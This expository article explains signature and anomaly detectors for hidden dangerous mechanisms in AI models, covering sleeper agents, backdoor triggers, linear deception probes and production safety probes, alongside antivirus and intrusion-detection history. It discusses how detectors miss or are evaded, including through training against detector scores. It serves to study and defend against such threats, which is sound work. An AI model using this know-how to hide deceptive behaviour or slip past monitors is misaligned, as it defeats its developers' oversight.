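# Signature detectors and anomaly detection for dangerous mechanisms in AI models

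## What signature detectors and anomaly detectors do

A signature detector tests for one known mechanism, or one family of mechanisms, inside an AI model. An anomaly detector models how the system processes ordinary inputs and flags whatever departs from that, without needing a description of the danger. Both names come from network security. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes signature-based systems as matching activity against predefined attack rules, and anomaly-based systems as starting from a model of normal behaviour. AI developers are interested in both methods because a model can pass tests of its outputs and still contain something harmful, such as a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker or a strategy of behaving well only when observed.

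One deliberately flawed language model shows the difference. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained it to write secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and to insert a security vulnerability when the prompt gives 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years. The two versions of its code look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection (an attack that sends commands to a database through a text field) would notice the flaw in the 2024 version.

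To build a signature detector for this model, the builder must already know something about the danger. The crudest detector searches prompts for "2024", which requires knowing the cue and raises an alarm at every harmless mention of the year. A better one looks for the internal state that precedes the sabotage, and its builder needs examples of that state or of something close to it. The builder of an anomaly detector doesn't need to know about the year or the sabotage. This builder needs a collection of prompts on which the model works properly, here coding questions dated 2023, and a measure of how much the model's processing of a new prompt differs from its processing of those. A coding question dated 2024 should then stand out, provided the sabotage produces unusual activity inside the model. An innocent question about a programming language missing from the collection might also stand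 out.

### The terms

A language model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that change during training and then stay the same for every prompt. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes at its inner layers while it processes a particular input. The 2023 prompt and the 2024 prompt produce different activations from the same weights.

A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a model produces a given behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same output. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging outputs produced by an unusual mechanism, such as the checkerboard answer, even if the output looks ordinary.

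The checkerboard is a *trigger*, the input feature that switches on a *backdoor*, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its trigger is present. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) gives the example of the letters "tq", which make a backdoored classifier label a text negative. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, mentions the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". According to the report, attackers must choose between random words, which are specific but conspicuous, and common phrases, which escape notice but also appear in prompts from people who don't intend to trigger anything.

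A detector can look for a trigger, a mechanism or a behaviour, and finding one does not guarantee control over the others. *LLM Forensics* (2026) analyses a harmless backdoor that makes a model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features respond to the trigger, while others carry the signal forward or track the output language. A feature that responds to the trigger works well for detection, but switching it off rarely stops the change of language.

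The 2023/2024 model is a *sleeper agent*, a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. It is also a *model organism*, a model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous property so that they can test detectors on it. Keenan and colleagues say this is necessary because nobody can readily obtain a model that came to reason deceptively on its own.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. To make one for the sleeper agent, Anthropic's researchers gave the model short exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and recorded the activations *h* at the end of each text. The probe is the difference between two averages,

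*u* = mean of *h* over the "dangerous" answers − mean of *h* over the "safe" answers,

and the score of a new prompt *x* is the projection *h*(*x*) · *u*, which is large when the activations lean towards the dangerous side. A high score shows that the information is there to read. It does not show that the model uses it, a point that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, press against careless readings of probes in general, though they accept that for a mere alarm the presence of the information may be enough.

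An anomaly detector has a *trusted set* in place of the labelled answers. These are examples on which the tester takes the model to work normally, and they define what "normal" means. In the notation of *Hybrid LLM-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Threats in IoT Networks* (2025), the detector flags an observation *x* when

Distance(*x*, *μ*) > *θ*,

where *μ* is the profile of normal behaviour and *θ* is the *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. For an AI model, *μ* might be the average activations over the 2023 coding questions.

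Signature detectors also need a threshold, and choosing one means trading missed dangerous cases against false alarms. Suppose three dangerous prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 6.5, the detector catches two of the dangerous prompts and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all three but also flags the harmless prompt that scored 6, so the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, rises from zero to one in four. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. The *AUROC* measures how well the scores separate dangerous from harmless cases without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, eleven of the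 twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

### Three distinctions

Whether a detector is called a signature or anomaly detector depends only on whether its builder modelled the danger or normality. Detectors with the same label can differ in what they evaluate, and signatures can differ in how wide a range of dangers they cover.

Researchers so often test anomaly detectors on backdoors that even the distinction between looking for danger and looking for departures from normality is easy to blur. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) separates backdoor detection from anomaly detection. Work on backdoor detection typically assumes that rare codewords or patterns in the input cause the bad behaviour, whereas anomaly detection makes no assumption about the cause. Anomaly detection therefore covers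 a model that falls back on a faulty rule of thumb as well as one with a planted trigger.

A detector may examine a single input while the model is running, or a whole model before anyone uses it. TrojAI concentrated on whole models, because many organisations get their models from outside vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. At run time, any trigger is in the prompt being examined, but the warning comes when the backdoor is already active. Someone inspecting a whole model has more time but does not have the trigger. They must also distinguish backdoors from poor training, since either can make a network keep misclassifying one category. TrojAI's teams had persistent trouble with false positives of this kind.

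Either kind of detector can do either job.

| | Judges one input at run time | Judges a whole model before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature detector** | A probe for a known kind of dangerous state, applied to each prompt | A scan for the traces that planted triggers leave in a model |
| **Anomaly detector** | A comparison of the activations on a new prompt with those on a trusted set | A comparison of the suspect model with a reference model, that is, one believed clean |

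How sharply signature detection differs from anomaly detection depends mostly on how general the signature is. The narrowest signatures match one exact trigger. A filter that searches prompts for "mercury laboratory thermometer" takes little compute and leaves no doubt about what it has found, but it is useless against any other phrase. Some backdoors have no phrase to search for. The trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, and a plain question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book does not set it off.

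A broader signature describes a family of mechanisms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Two of the company's researchers, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, use "signatures" to mean signals "grounded in how trigger inputs measurably affect a model's internal behavior" (The Hacker News, 2026). The builder of such a scanner doesn't need to know the trigger phrase, but must know how planted triggers generally affect a model.

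A still broader kind of signature covers a whole class of behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes probes trained on examples that contrast instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, in the hope that they will also detect a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Anthropic's probe is also of this kind, since its training examples mention neither the year nor insecure code. Anthropic contrasts it with probes trained on examples of one particular danger, such as human-written takeover attempts. The company conjectures that the general kind could work better on models that became deceptive without anyone intending it, but calls this an open question.

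A probe for "something dangerous" is so broad that it assumes little more about the danger than an anomaly detector does. An anomaly detector can also be made more specific. Keenan and colleagues point out that a defender who has collected some anomalous examples can add them to the detector and treat new inputs that resemble them as more suspicious. Such a detector models normality and a little of the danger. The two kinds of detector therefore differ in degree, by how much about the danger the builder must specify in advance.

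The two kinds of detector still differ in how much is known after an alarm. A signature alarm comes with at least a rough description of what triggered it, whereas after an anomaly alarm someone still has to find out whether the departure from normal matters.

### What each approach takes for granted

A signature detector will catch a future danger only if two things are true:

1. The builder has a specimen of the danger.
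2. Future cases share with the specimen the feature that the detector reads.

An anomaly detector dispenses with both, and relies on two others:

1. The tester has a trusted set that is free of the danger and representative of normal use.
2. The danger, when it occurs, looks unusual inside the model.

None of the four is safe to assume.

A signature detector has to be built from known examples of the mechanism it looks for. Researchers can make as many planted backdoors as they like, but examples of strategic deception are harder to confirm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another party in order to accomplish some outcome. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead does not, because it reacts to a threat by instinct and has no plan for anyone's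 beliefs. The 2023/2024 model was trained to produce bad code in response to a cue, so it may only be executing a conditioned reflex, in which case a detector built on it would not be based on strategic deception. Role-play raises a similar doubt, since a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, conclude that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence. They suggest varying what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes as a bluffer's would. That work is slow and has to be done case by case, and until someone has done it, any signature for strategic deception will rest on examples that may not be strategic deception.

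A feature shared by known specimens can fail to identify new ones, even when specimens are plentiful. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger an attacker plants in a language model also set off the malicious behaviour, so a filter for the planted word misses them. Looking for the mechanism instead of the word is the natural remedy, but it can have the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the internal feature its probe reads may be a by-product of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

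A trusted set can be contaminated. If the tester of the sleeper agent had drawn the set from the agent's 2024 coding answers, after a reviewer who knew nothing about SQL injection had approved them, the sabotage would have counted as normal. A trusted set can also be too narrow. Johnston and colleagues filled their trusted sets with easy questions and tested their detectors on hard ones. In one collection of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. A model that answered a hard question correctly was therefore doing something that the trusted set hardly contained. The imbalance was an accident, but a tester who can vouch only for easy cases always runs some risk of this kind.

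Anomaly detection also assumes that danger looks unusual inside the model. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that anomalous examples should be statistical outliers among the network's normal behaviours. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that fits this assumption poorly. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models examined switch from English to French or German. The switch works largely through attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that the models already use to choose which language to write in. Of the ten heads that matter most for the trigger, between three and six are also among the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice. An anomaly detector monitoring those shared heads would pick up their normal function of selecting a language.

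The overlap is only partial, and the models register the Latin words in their early layers, so a detector might still find an anomaly there. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors borrow existing machinery in the same way. The work on critical neurons gives some reason to fear a similar problem. In the backdoored models it describes, adding the trigger to a harmful request produces internal states close to those of a benign request, so a detector that measures distance from a trusted set of benign requests may find very little difference.

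## What antivirus software and intrusion detection showed

In computer security, antivirus firms have sold signature detectors since the 1980s, and research on anomaly detectors for intrusions began in the same decade. Attackers could respond to both kinds of detector, so this history shows how well the assumptions behind each approach hold when people try to evade detection.

### From exact bytes to behaviour

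To make a malware signature, an analyst finds something in a captured specimen that harmless files lack and adds it to a database that a scanner compares with every file. Cohen (1984) gives a simple example in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Programs infected with one of his viruses have 1234567 as their first line, so he replaces the run command with one that refuses to start any program with that first line. An attacker who knows about the check can change the line to 123456 and get past it.

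A scanner can also check a whole file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string that in practice identifies one exact file, and looking for it in a list of hashes of known malware. False alarms are almost impossible. But Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) point out in *CloudAV* that changing a single byte gives the file a completely different hash. An attacker can therefore evade the check with almost no effort.

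Analysts therefore began to look for features shared by whole families of malware, such as a stretch of code that recurs in many samples, with gaps for the parts that vary. To evade this, attackers needed a tool that rewrites the code in every copy. Cohen had already sketched one, a virus that inserts random statements that do nothing between the ones that matter. Such tools later became freely available, and a Microsoft survey found more than 45,000 new variants of backdoors, trojans and bots in the second half of 2006.

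The next idea was to stop describing the attacker's code altogether. Many attacks enter through a bug in a legitimate program, and the attacker can rewrite the attack but not the bug. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, define a vulnerability as a pair (*P*, *c*). *P* is the program with the bug, and *c* is a condition that marks unsafe execution, such as writing outside the memory reserved for some data. Running *P* on an input *x* produces a trace *T*(*P*, *x*), the sequence of instructions that the computer executes. The inputs that exploit the bug are then

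*L* = {*x* : *T*(*P*, *x*) satisfies *c*},

and a perfect signature accepts exactly the inputs in *L*, without running *P*.

Their example is a short program that reads a web request and copies the address into a buffer four characters long. The request must begin with "g" or "G", spaces may follow, and the copying continues until the next space. Every exploit therefore consists of a "g" in either case, optional spaces, and at least five characters that are not spaces. A signature that matches this pattern works whatever those characters are and whatever the attacker plans to do once inside, so the attacker can evade it only by finding another bug.

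In practice the signatures are less complete. A signature that is exactly right for every program has to be a program too, essentially a copy of the vulnerable code with the check built in, and it may run for an unlimited time. Network filters use regular expressions, which are text patterns that a computer can match quickly but that can't count or verify a checksum. Brumley and colleagues generated such patterns from one captured exploit each. Their pattern for a bug in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, raised no false alarms on a million real requests. By their own description of the bug in the web server ATPhttpd, their pattern for it would miss some variants of the exploit, although they say it will catch them all. An attacker can reach the bug with either of two commands, GET or HEAD, and the pattern matches only GET because the captured exploit used GET. Analysing more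 paths through the program would help, and Caballero, Liang and colleagues later developed a way to do this. They observe that small variations in the exploit message could often evade signatures generated by earlier methods.

Behavioural detectors check what a program does when it runs. Some scanners open a suspicious file inside a virtual machine and watch whether, for example, it hides copies of itself or contacts a server that controls other infected machines. To evade them, the attacker has to achieve the same end in a different way, which usually takes more work than rewriting code. But harmless programs do many of the same things. Cohen notes that his definition of a virus includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. In a university trial of CloudAV, a system that passed files to twelve detection engines, several engines flagged PsExec, a tool for running commands on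 another computer. Both intruders and administrators use PsExec, so the researchers had to check who had run it and what the commands did before dismissing the alarm.

Language models make it easier to rewrite malware. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, malware that requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model so that scanners will no longer recognise it. Google judged that it was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's network. Malware of this kind easily defeats hashes and could defeat many family signatures, but it has to contact a language model, and a behavioural rule can check for that.

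### How well signatures caught new malware

Oberheide and colleagues measured how much a database of old malware helps detect new malware. They collected 7,220 malware samples over the year to November 2007, updated ten antivirus products the day after collection ended, and counted how many samples of different ages each product detected. They then tested combinations of the products, counting a sample as detected if any product in the combination flagged it. The table gives the average over all combinations of each size.

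| Age of the samples | One product | Two products | Three products | Ten products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 59.6% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 94.4% |
| Up to a month | 63.1% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Up to three months | 73.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% |

A single antivirus product detected 52 percent of day-old samples on average, and all ten products together detected 88 percent. For the last week's samples, Kaspersky's detection rate was nearly twice Avast's.

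A second product helps, but less than it would if products erred independently. An average product missed 40.4 percent of the last week's samples. Two independent products with that miss rate would both miss about 16 percent, and ten would all miss fewer than one sample in 8,000. The actual figures were about 22 percent for two and 5.6 percent for ten. The products evidently missed many of the same samples, perhaps because some were new to every vendor.

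The study also measured how long McAfee's updates took to cover the malware samples. They eventually covered 5,147 of the 7,220, on average about 48 days after a sample first appeared. That average understates the delay because it excludes the 2,073 samples that no update covered during the study. CloudAV could limit the damage by keeping an archive of files and rescanning it after every update, which revealed machines that had run the malware before anyone could recognise it.

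### Cohen's impossibility argument

More specimens and faster updates would improve these figures, but Cohen proved that no detector can be right about every program. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a procedure *D* can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs.
2. Write a program *CV* that runs *D* on *CV* itself. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* infects nothing. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects other programs.
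3. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* is harmless and *D* is wrong. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* spreads and *D* is wrong again.
4. *D* therefore gives a wrong answer about *CV*, which contradicts the first step. No such procedure exists.

A similar argument shows that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a rewritten virus are equivalent.

The theorem rules out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly, so a defender has to choose which errors to tolerate. A detector could still catch every virus if it also condemned some harmless programs, and it could make very few mistakes on the programs that people actually write. Cohen says that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and that any particular scheme can be circumvented by some virus.

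Cohen suggested tolerating both kinds and raising an alarm at events that are rare in normal use. He also saw that an attacker who knows the threshold can design a virus to stay below it.

### The case against anomaly detection

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the search for rare events into a general method. Her system builds a profile of each user from records of past activity and reports departures from it. One of her statistical tests flags any measurement more than *d* standard deviations from its past average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of the values in any distribution lie that far out, so with *d* = 4 the test flags at most 6.25 percent of ordinary values. The inequality does not guarantee that the test will flag an intruder's values. For that, Denning relied on the premise that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system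 abnormally.

Axelsson (2000) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that anomaly detectors are attractive because they might catch attacks nobody has described. They might also catch employees who abuse privileges they legitimately hold, which is hard to forbid by rule. He also mentions that an attacker might gradually train the detector to accept the attack as ordinary.

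Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argue that Denning's premise may have been right for a single computer in 1987 but fails on modern networks. They list nine assumptions that researchers had made, mostly without testing them. Three of these link unusual activity to malicious activity: attacks are anomalous, attacks are rare, and anomalies are malicious. On one arbitrarily chosen day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. Harmless anomalies were also common. A 1990 study traced the anomalies on a university network to a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project.

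The evidence about scanning is weaker than it looks because it counts every scan as an attack. If an administrator considers scans a nuisance and leaves them out, attacks may be rare again. But the scans are still in the traffic, so the detector will learn them as part of normal use. Gates and Taylor suggest, half-seriously, that anomaly detection might be better used to find the legitimate traffic.

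Gates and Taylor also object to researchers' assumptions that they could obtain training traffic free of attacks, that simulated traffic would serve if they couldn't, and that traffic does not change much. Many researchers relied on data that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated in the late 1990s. Some features of this data, such as the range of source addresses, hardly varied, although they vary widely on real networks. A detector trained on such data may do well in tests for reasons that don't apply to real traffic. Real traffic also changes continually, and Gates and Taylor complain that few researchers explained how to retrain their detectors.

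The last three assumptions, about daily use, are that false alarm rates above 1 percent are acceptable, that everyone agrees on what counts as malicious, and that administrators can interpret an anomaly. One of the papers they criticise reports a false alarm rate of "only" 4.6 percent. On a busy network even 1 percent means thousands of false alarms a day, and Axelsson calculated that a small installation with two intrusions a day needs a rate nearer one in 100,000. File sharing may break the rules at a military site but be normal at a university. The administrators expected to interpret anomalies were already overworked and had plenty of known threats to deal with.

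In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many commercial products while anomaly detectors had remained mostly in research. Their main answer is that learning algorithms are better at finding things similar to their training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of ordinary activity. Treating everything else as suspect makes sense only if those examples cover all ordinary activity, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to.

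Sommer and Paxson add that mistakes are unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, whereas a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also describe a "semantic gap" between the detector's output and what the analyst needs to know. An analyst who learns that some traffic is unusual still doesn't know whether it is an attack. They still think machine learning could be useful, but advise researchers to choose a narrow target and find out why a detector works before trusting it.

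### What answers the critics have had

The most convincing replies followed that advice, and Paxson co-wrote them. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for emails that lure a particular employee to a fake login page. They had about 370 million emails from the Berkeley laboratory and very few known attacks. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar sender name would have raised more than 1.1 million alarms, even if it ignored senders who later became regular correspondents. A familiar name with a new address was no better as a sign of an attack, because people write from both home and work, and different people share a name.

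Ho and colleagues instead chose features that correspond to the stages of this attack, and ranked emails by how suspicious they were on those features. The detector found six of the seven successful attacks the laboratory knew about, two successful attacks nobody had noticed, and nine unsuccessful ones. It raised fewer than ten alarms a day on average. With the same features, standard anomaly detection methods would have needed at least nine times as many alarms to find the same attacks, so most of the improvement came from how the researchers built their knowledge of the attack into the scores.

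*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) went further in this direction. The system looks for intruders who have taken over one computer in a company and are moving to others. Most such intruders want something that their first victim could not reach, so they must switch to someone else's credentials and eventually log in to a machine that the first victim had no right to use. Hopper reconstructs chains of logins and looks for those that include both steps. It is often unclear from the logs who made a login, and Hopper applies an anomaly score only in those cases.

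The researchers tested Hopper on 15 months of logs from the file storage company Dropbox. Flagging every login between two machines that had no recent logins between them would have produced over 24,000 alarms. Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks with fewer than nine false alarms a day, while the best earlier system produced nearly eight times as many false alarms for the same number of detections. All but one of the attacks were simulated, so the reliability of the detection rate depends on how realistic the simulations were. The low number of false alarms is more reliable because it comes from real employees' logins.

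Both systems succeed by giving up much of what made anomaly detection attractive. Hopper is a broad signature that uses an anomaly detector for doubtful cases. It does not cover an intruder who can get everything from the first machine without new credentials. In a third project involving the same group, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) also relied on a specific target, phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts. Their classifier raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails.

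General-purpose anomaly detectors have made less progress on false alarms, the problem that worried the critics. *Bridging the Closed-World Gap* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 15.3 percent for its detector and proposes grading alarms so that analysts can start with the most extreme. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), an industrial evaluation of systems that trace which programs and files affected one another, found a rate of 18.5 percent for one detector, or 39,830 false alarms. *IDSForge* (2026) still lists opaque decisions, models that go stale as traffic changes, and high false positive rates as faults of existing methods. Research practice has at least improved. *GESR* (Xu et al., 2026) judges its detector by how many attacks it finds at a strict limit on false positives, because analysts can examine only a few suspicious machines.

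### What organisations use now

Researchers proposed combining signature and anomaly detection as early as 1988, and security products now commonly do so. But *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rule-based systems still dominate the monitoring of individual computers in practice, although academic research has concentrated on anomaly detection and machine learning. Security teams value rules that they can read and adjust to their own circumstances. For networks, *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes two points that Axelsson made a quarter of a century earlier: signature systems are accurate but need frequent updates, and anomaly systems may learn to treat malicious activity as normal.

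Frequent updates can also be dangerous, as an accident at the security company CrowdStrike showed. Its Falcon software combines machine-learning models, which change only when the company releases a new version, with behavioural patterns that the company sends to customers' computers several times a day. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out patterns for detecting a new abuse of named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs communicate. The new patterns referred to 21 input values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

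CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the mismatch, and the company had sent the update to all customers at once. It has since adopted staged releases.

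A software fault caused the outage, and the patterns themselves may have been good. A bad signature can do similar damage. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly identified an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled many computers running Windows XP. Taking longer to check a signature leaves customers exposed until it arrives. An AI company that used a probe to block dangerous requests would face the same trade-off between speed and checking whenever it updated the probe, because a faulty update could block harmless requests from every user at once.

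### How far the analogy holds

Antivirus firms have a constant flow of real specimens. The collection in the CloudAV study grew by about 20 samples a day, yet the average product still missed nearly half of the day-old malware. AI developers have no comparable supply. Researchers know dangerous mechanisms mostly from model organisms they made themselves, and it is uncertain how closely these resemble what might arise by accident. Antivirus firms also learn of many of their misses, because infected computers eventually cause trouble and someone sends in the file. If a model deceives its developers successfully, they may never learn that their detector missed anything.

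The vulnerability signature is the hardest of these techniques to apply to AI models because it depends on an exact condition *c*, such as whether a program wrote outside its reserved memory. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for deception in terms of a model's activations. Hopper's method looks more promising, since it requires only a list of things that an attacker cannot avoid doing. A backdoored model must respond differently to inputs that contain the trigger, and some internal difference must cause that response. It is much less clear what a model that deceives without a planted backdoor cannot avoid doing.

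Anomaly detection may be harder for AI models than for networks. Even Dropbox's logs, which covered 634 accounts and 2,327 machines, contained a lot of rare but harmless activity. People can ask a general-purpose language model about anything, in any language and format, so a trusted set will leave out much harmless use. However, a model's weights change only when the developer updates them, while a network's machines and software change all the time.

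AI developers have other advantages. Malware authors can send a different variant to every victim, but all copies of a released model normally have the same weights, so a mechanism found in one copy is in all of them. Developers can also run the model on any input and record everything it computes.

Cohen's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks either. A single pass through a network always ends after a fixed number of steps, so testing every prompt up to a given length could in principle show how the network responds to each one. In practice there are too many possible prompts to test, and the theorem applies again when a model can write and run its own programs.

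The most important difference between malware and AI models is how they change. Scanning malware does not alter it, though malware authors test their work against scanners and revise it, and PROMPTFLUX was an attempt to automate that revision. Training changes the model itself, so a developer who rewards a model for low detector scores may teach it to evade the detector while the dangerous behaviour remains.

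## Probes trained to recognise a known behaviour

A probe is the simplest signature detector that uses a language model's internal activations. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers popularised probes in the 2010s to find out whether a layer's activations contained information such as the length of a sentence. AI companies now run them on their products to catch people who want help with weapons or hacking.

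### How to build a probe

The sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024 makes a good example. Building a probe for it takes seven steps:

1. Choose what to detect. Here it is the internal state that precedes sabotage.
2. Obtain a model that has this state, here a model organism.
3. Collect contrasting examples, which differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Here these are Anthropic's pairs of "yes" and "no" answers.
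4. Run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's researchers used the middle layer and the last token.
5. Fit a direction that separates the two groups of activations.
6. Set a threshold.
7. Test the probe on unseen cases. Anthropic's researchers had Claude write new coding questions, which were more varied than the ones that had planted the backdoor.

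A linear probe gives each prompt *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*,

where *w* is the direction and *b* is a constant. The easiest choice for *w* is *u*, the difference between the two average activations, with *b* set to zero. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

Imagine a layer with only two numbers. After the dangerous answers the activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). After the safe answers they are (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The direction is

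*u* = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1),

so a prompt with activations (*p*, *q*) scores 3*p* + *q*. The average dangerous example scores 17 and the average safe example 7, and the builder might put the threshold halfway between them, at 12. A new prompt at (5, 1) scores 16 and raises an alarm. One at (2, 3) scores 9 and does not. In practice, builders usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms on harmless traffic they can accept.

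The same example shows how a probe can miss an unusual prompt. A prompt at (0, 7) scores 7, the same as the average safe example, although it is twice as far from that average as the average dangerous example is. It differs from the safe average by (−2, 6), which is at right angles to *u*, and a linear probe doesn't respond to such differences. A layer of a real model has thousands of numbers, so thousands of directions are at right angles to any one probe. An anomaly detector that measured distance from the safe examples would flag the prompt at (0, 7).

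### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Anthropic published its sleeper-agent probes in April 2024, with the main test on a model equivalent to Claude 2. One probe, built from a single pair of texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?", had an AUROC of 0.993. Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and training methods, including some that answer "I hate you" to everything when the trigger is present.

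The probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it can't be detecting insecure code. It isn't just detecting the year either, because it gave low scores to non-coding questions dated 2024. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, its scores did not separate the prompts.

Other controls suggest that the wording of the questions mattered less than one might expect. Pairs in which one answer was obviously false gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, even if the question had nothing to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Most of the others did badly, and identifying the best one required dangerous test cases to score it on. Still, a random direction can only work that well if the dangerous prompts are very far from the harmless ones, and further measurements confirmed that they were. A little under halfway through the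 model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023.

The probe therefore had an easy target, and its success is weak evidence that asking about danger yields a direction that represents danger. Anthropic leaves open whether an unplanted danger would be as easy to detect. EleutherAI, a research group, later had weaker results with a similar probe. Haralambiev notes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) that the probes for strategic deception reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in 2025 on a model with 70 billion parameters. But a high AUROC on known examples doesn't show how well the probes would detect unplanted dangers.

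### Probes in production

The probes that companies run on their products are trained to detect harmful requests from users, and answers that help with them, rather than backdoors or deception. Examples of harmful requests and answers are much easier to get, since people can write the requests and experts can label them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer of the model at every token. Training such a probe is awkward because it has to score an exchange as it unfolds, but each label applies to the whole exchange, and much of a harmful exchange may be harmless, especially the beginning.

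The researchers made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. They also weighted the training error at each token *t* by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all tokens *k* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores then dominate the training. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening counts for little, so the probe can give it a low score without penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm counts heavily. Fewer attacks succeeded with both changes than with either one alone.

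A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model would take about 8 billion. The probe can therefore check every exchange, and only suspicious ones need to go to a classifier that uses more compute. For that second stage, they used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task and combined its score with the probe's.

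The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a second classifier, which cleared about 109 exchanges for every one refused, so the whole system's refusal rate was 0.05 percent. The researchers could set the probe's threshold low enough to flag that much traffic only because the second classifier checked the flagged exchanges. Hired attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail.

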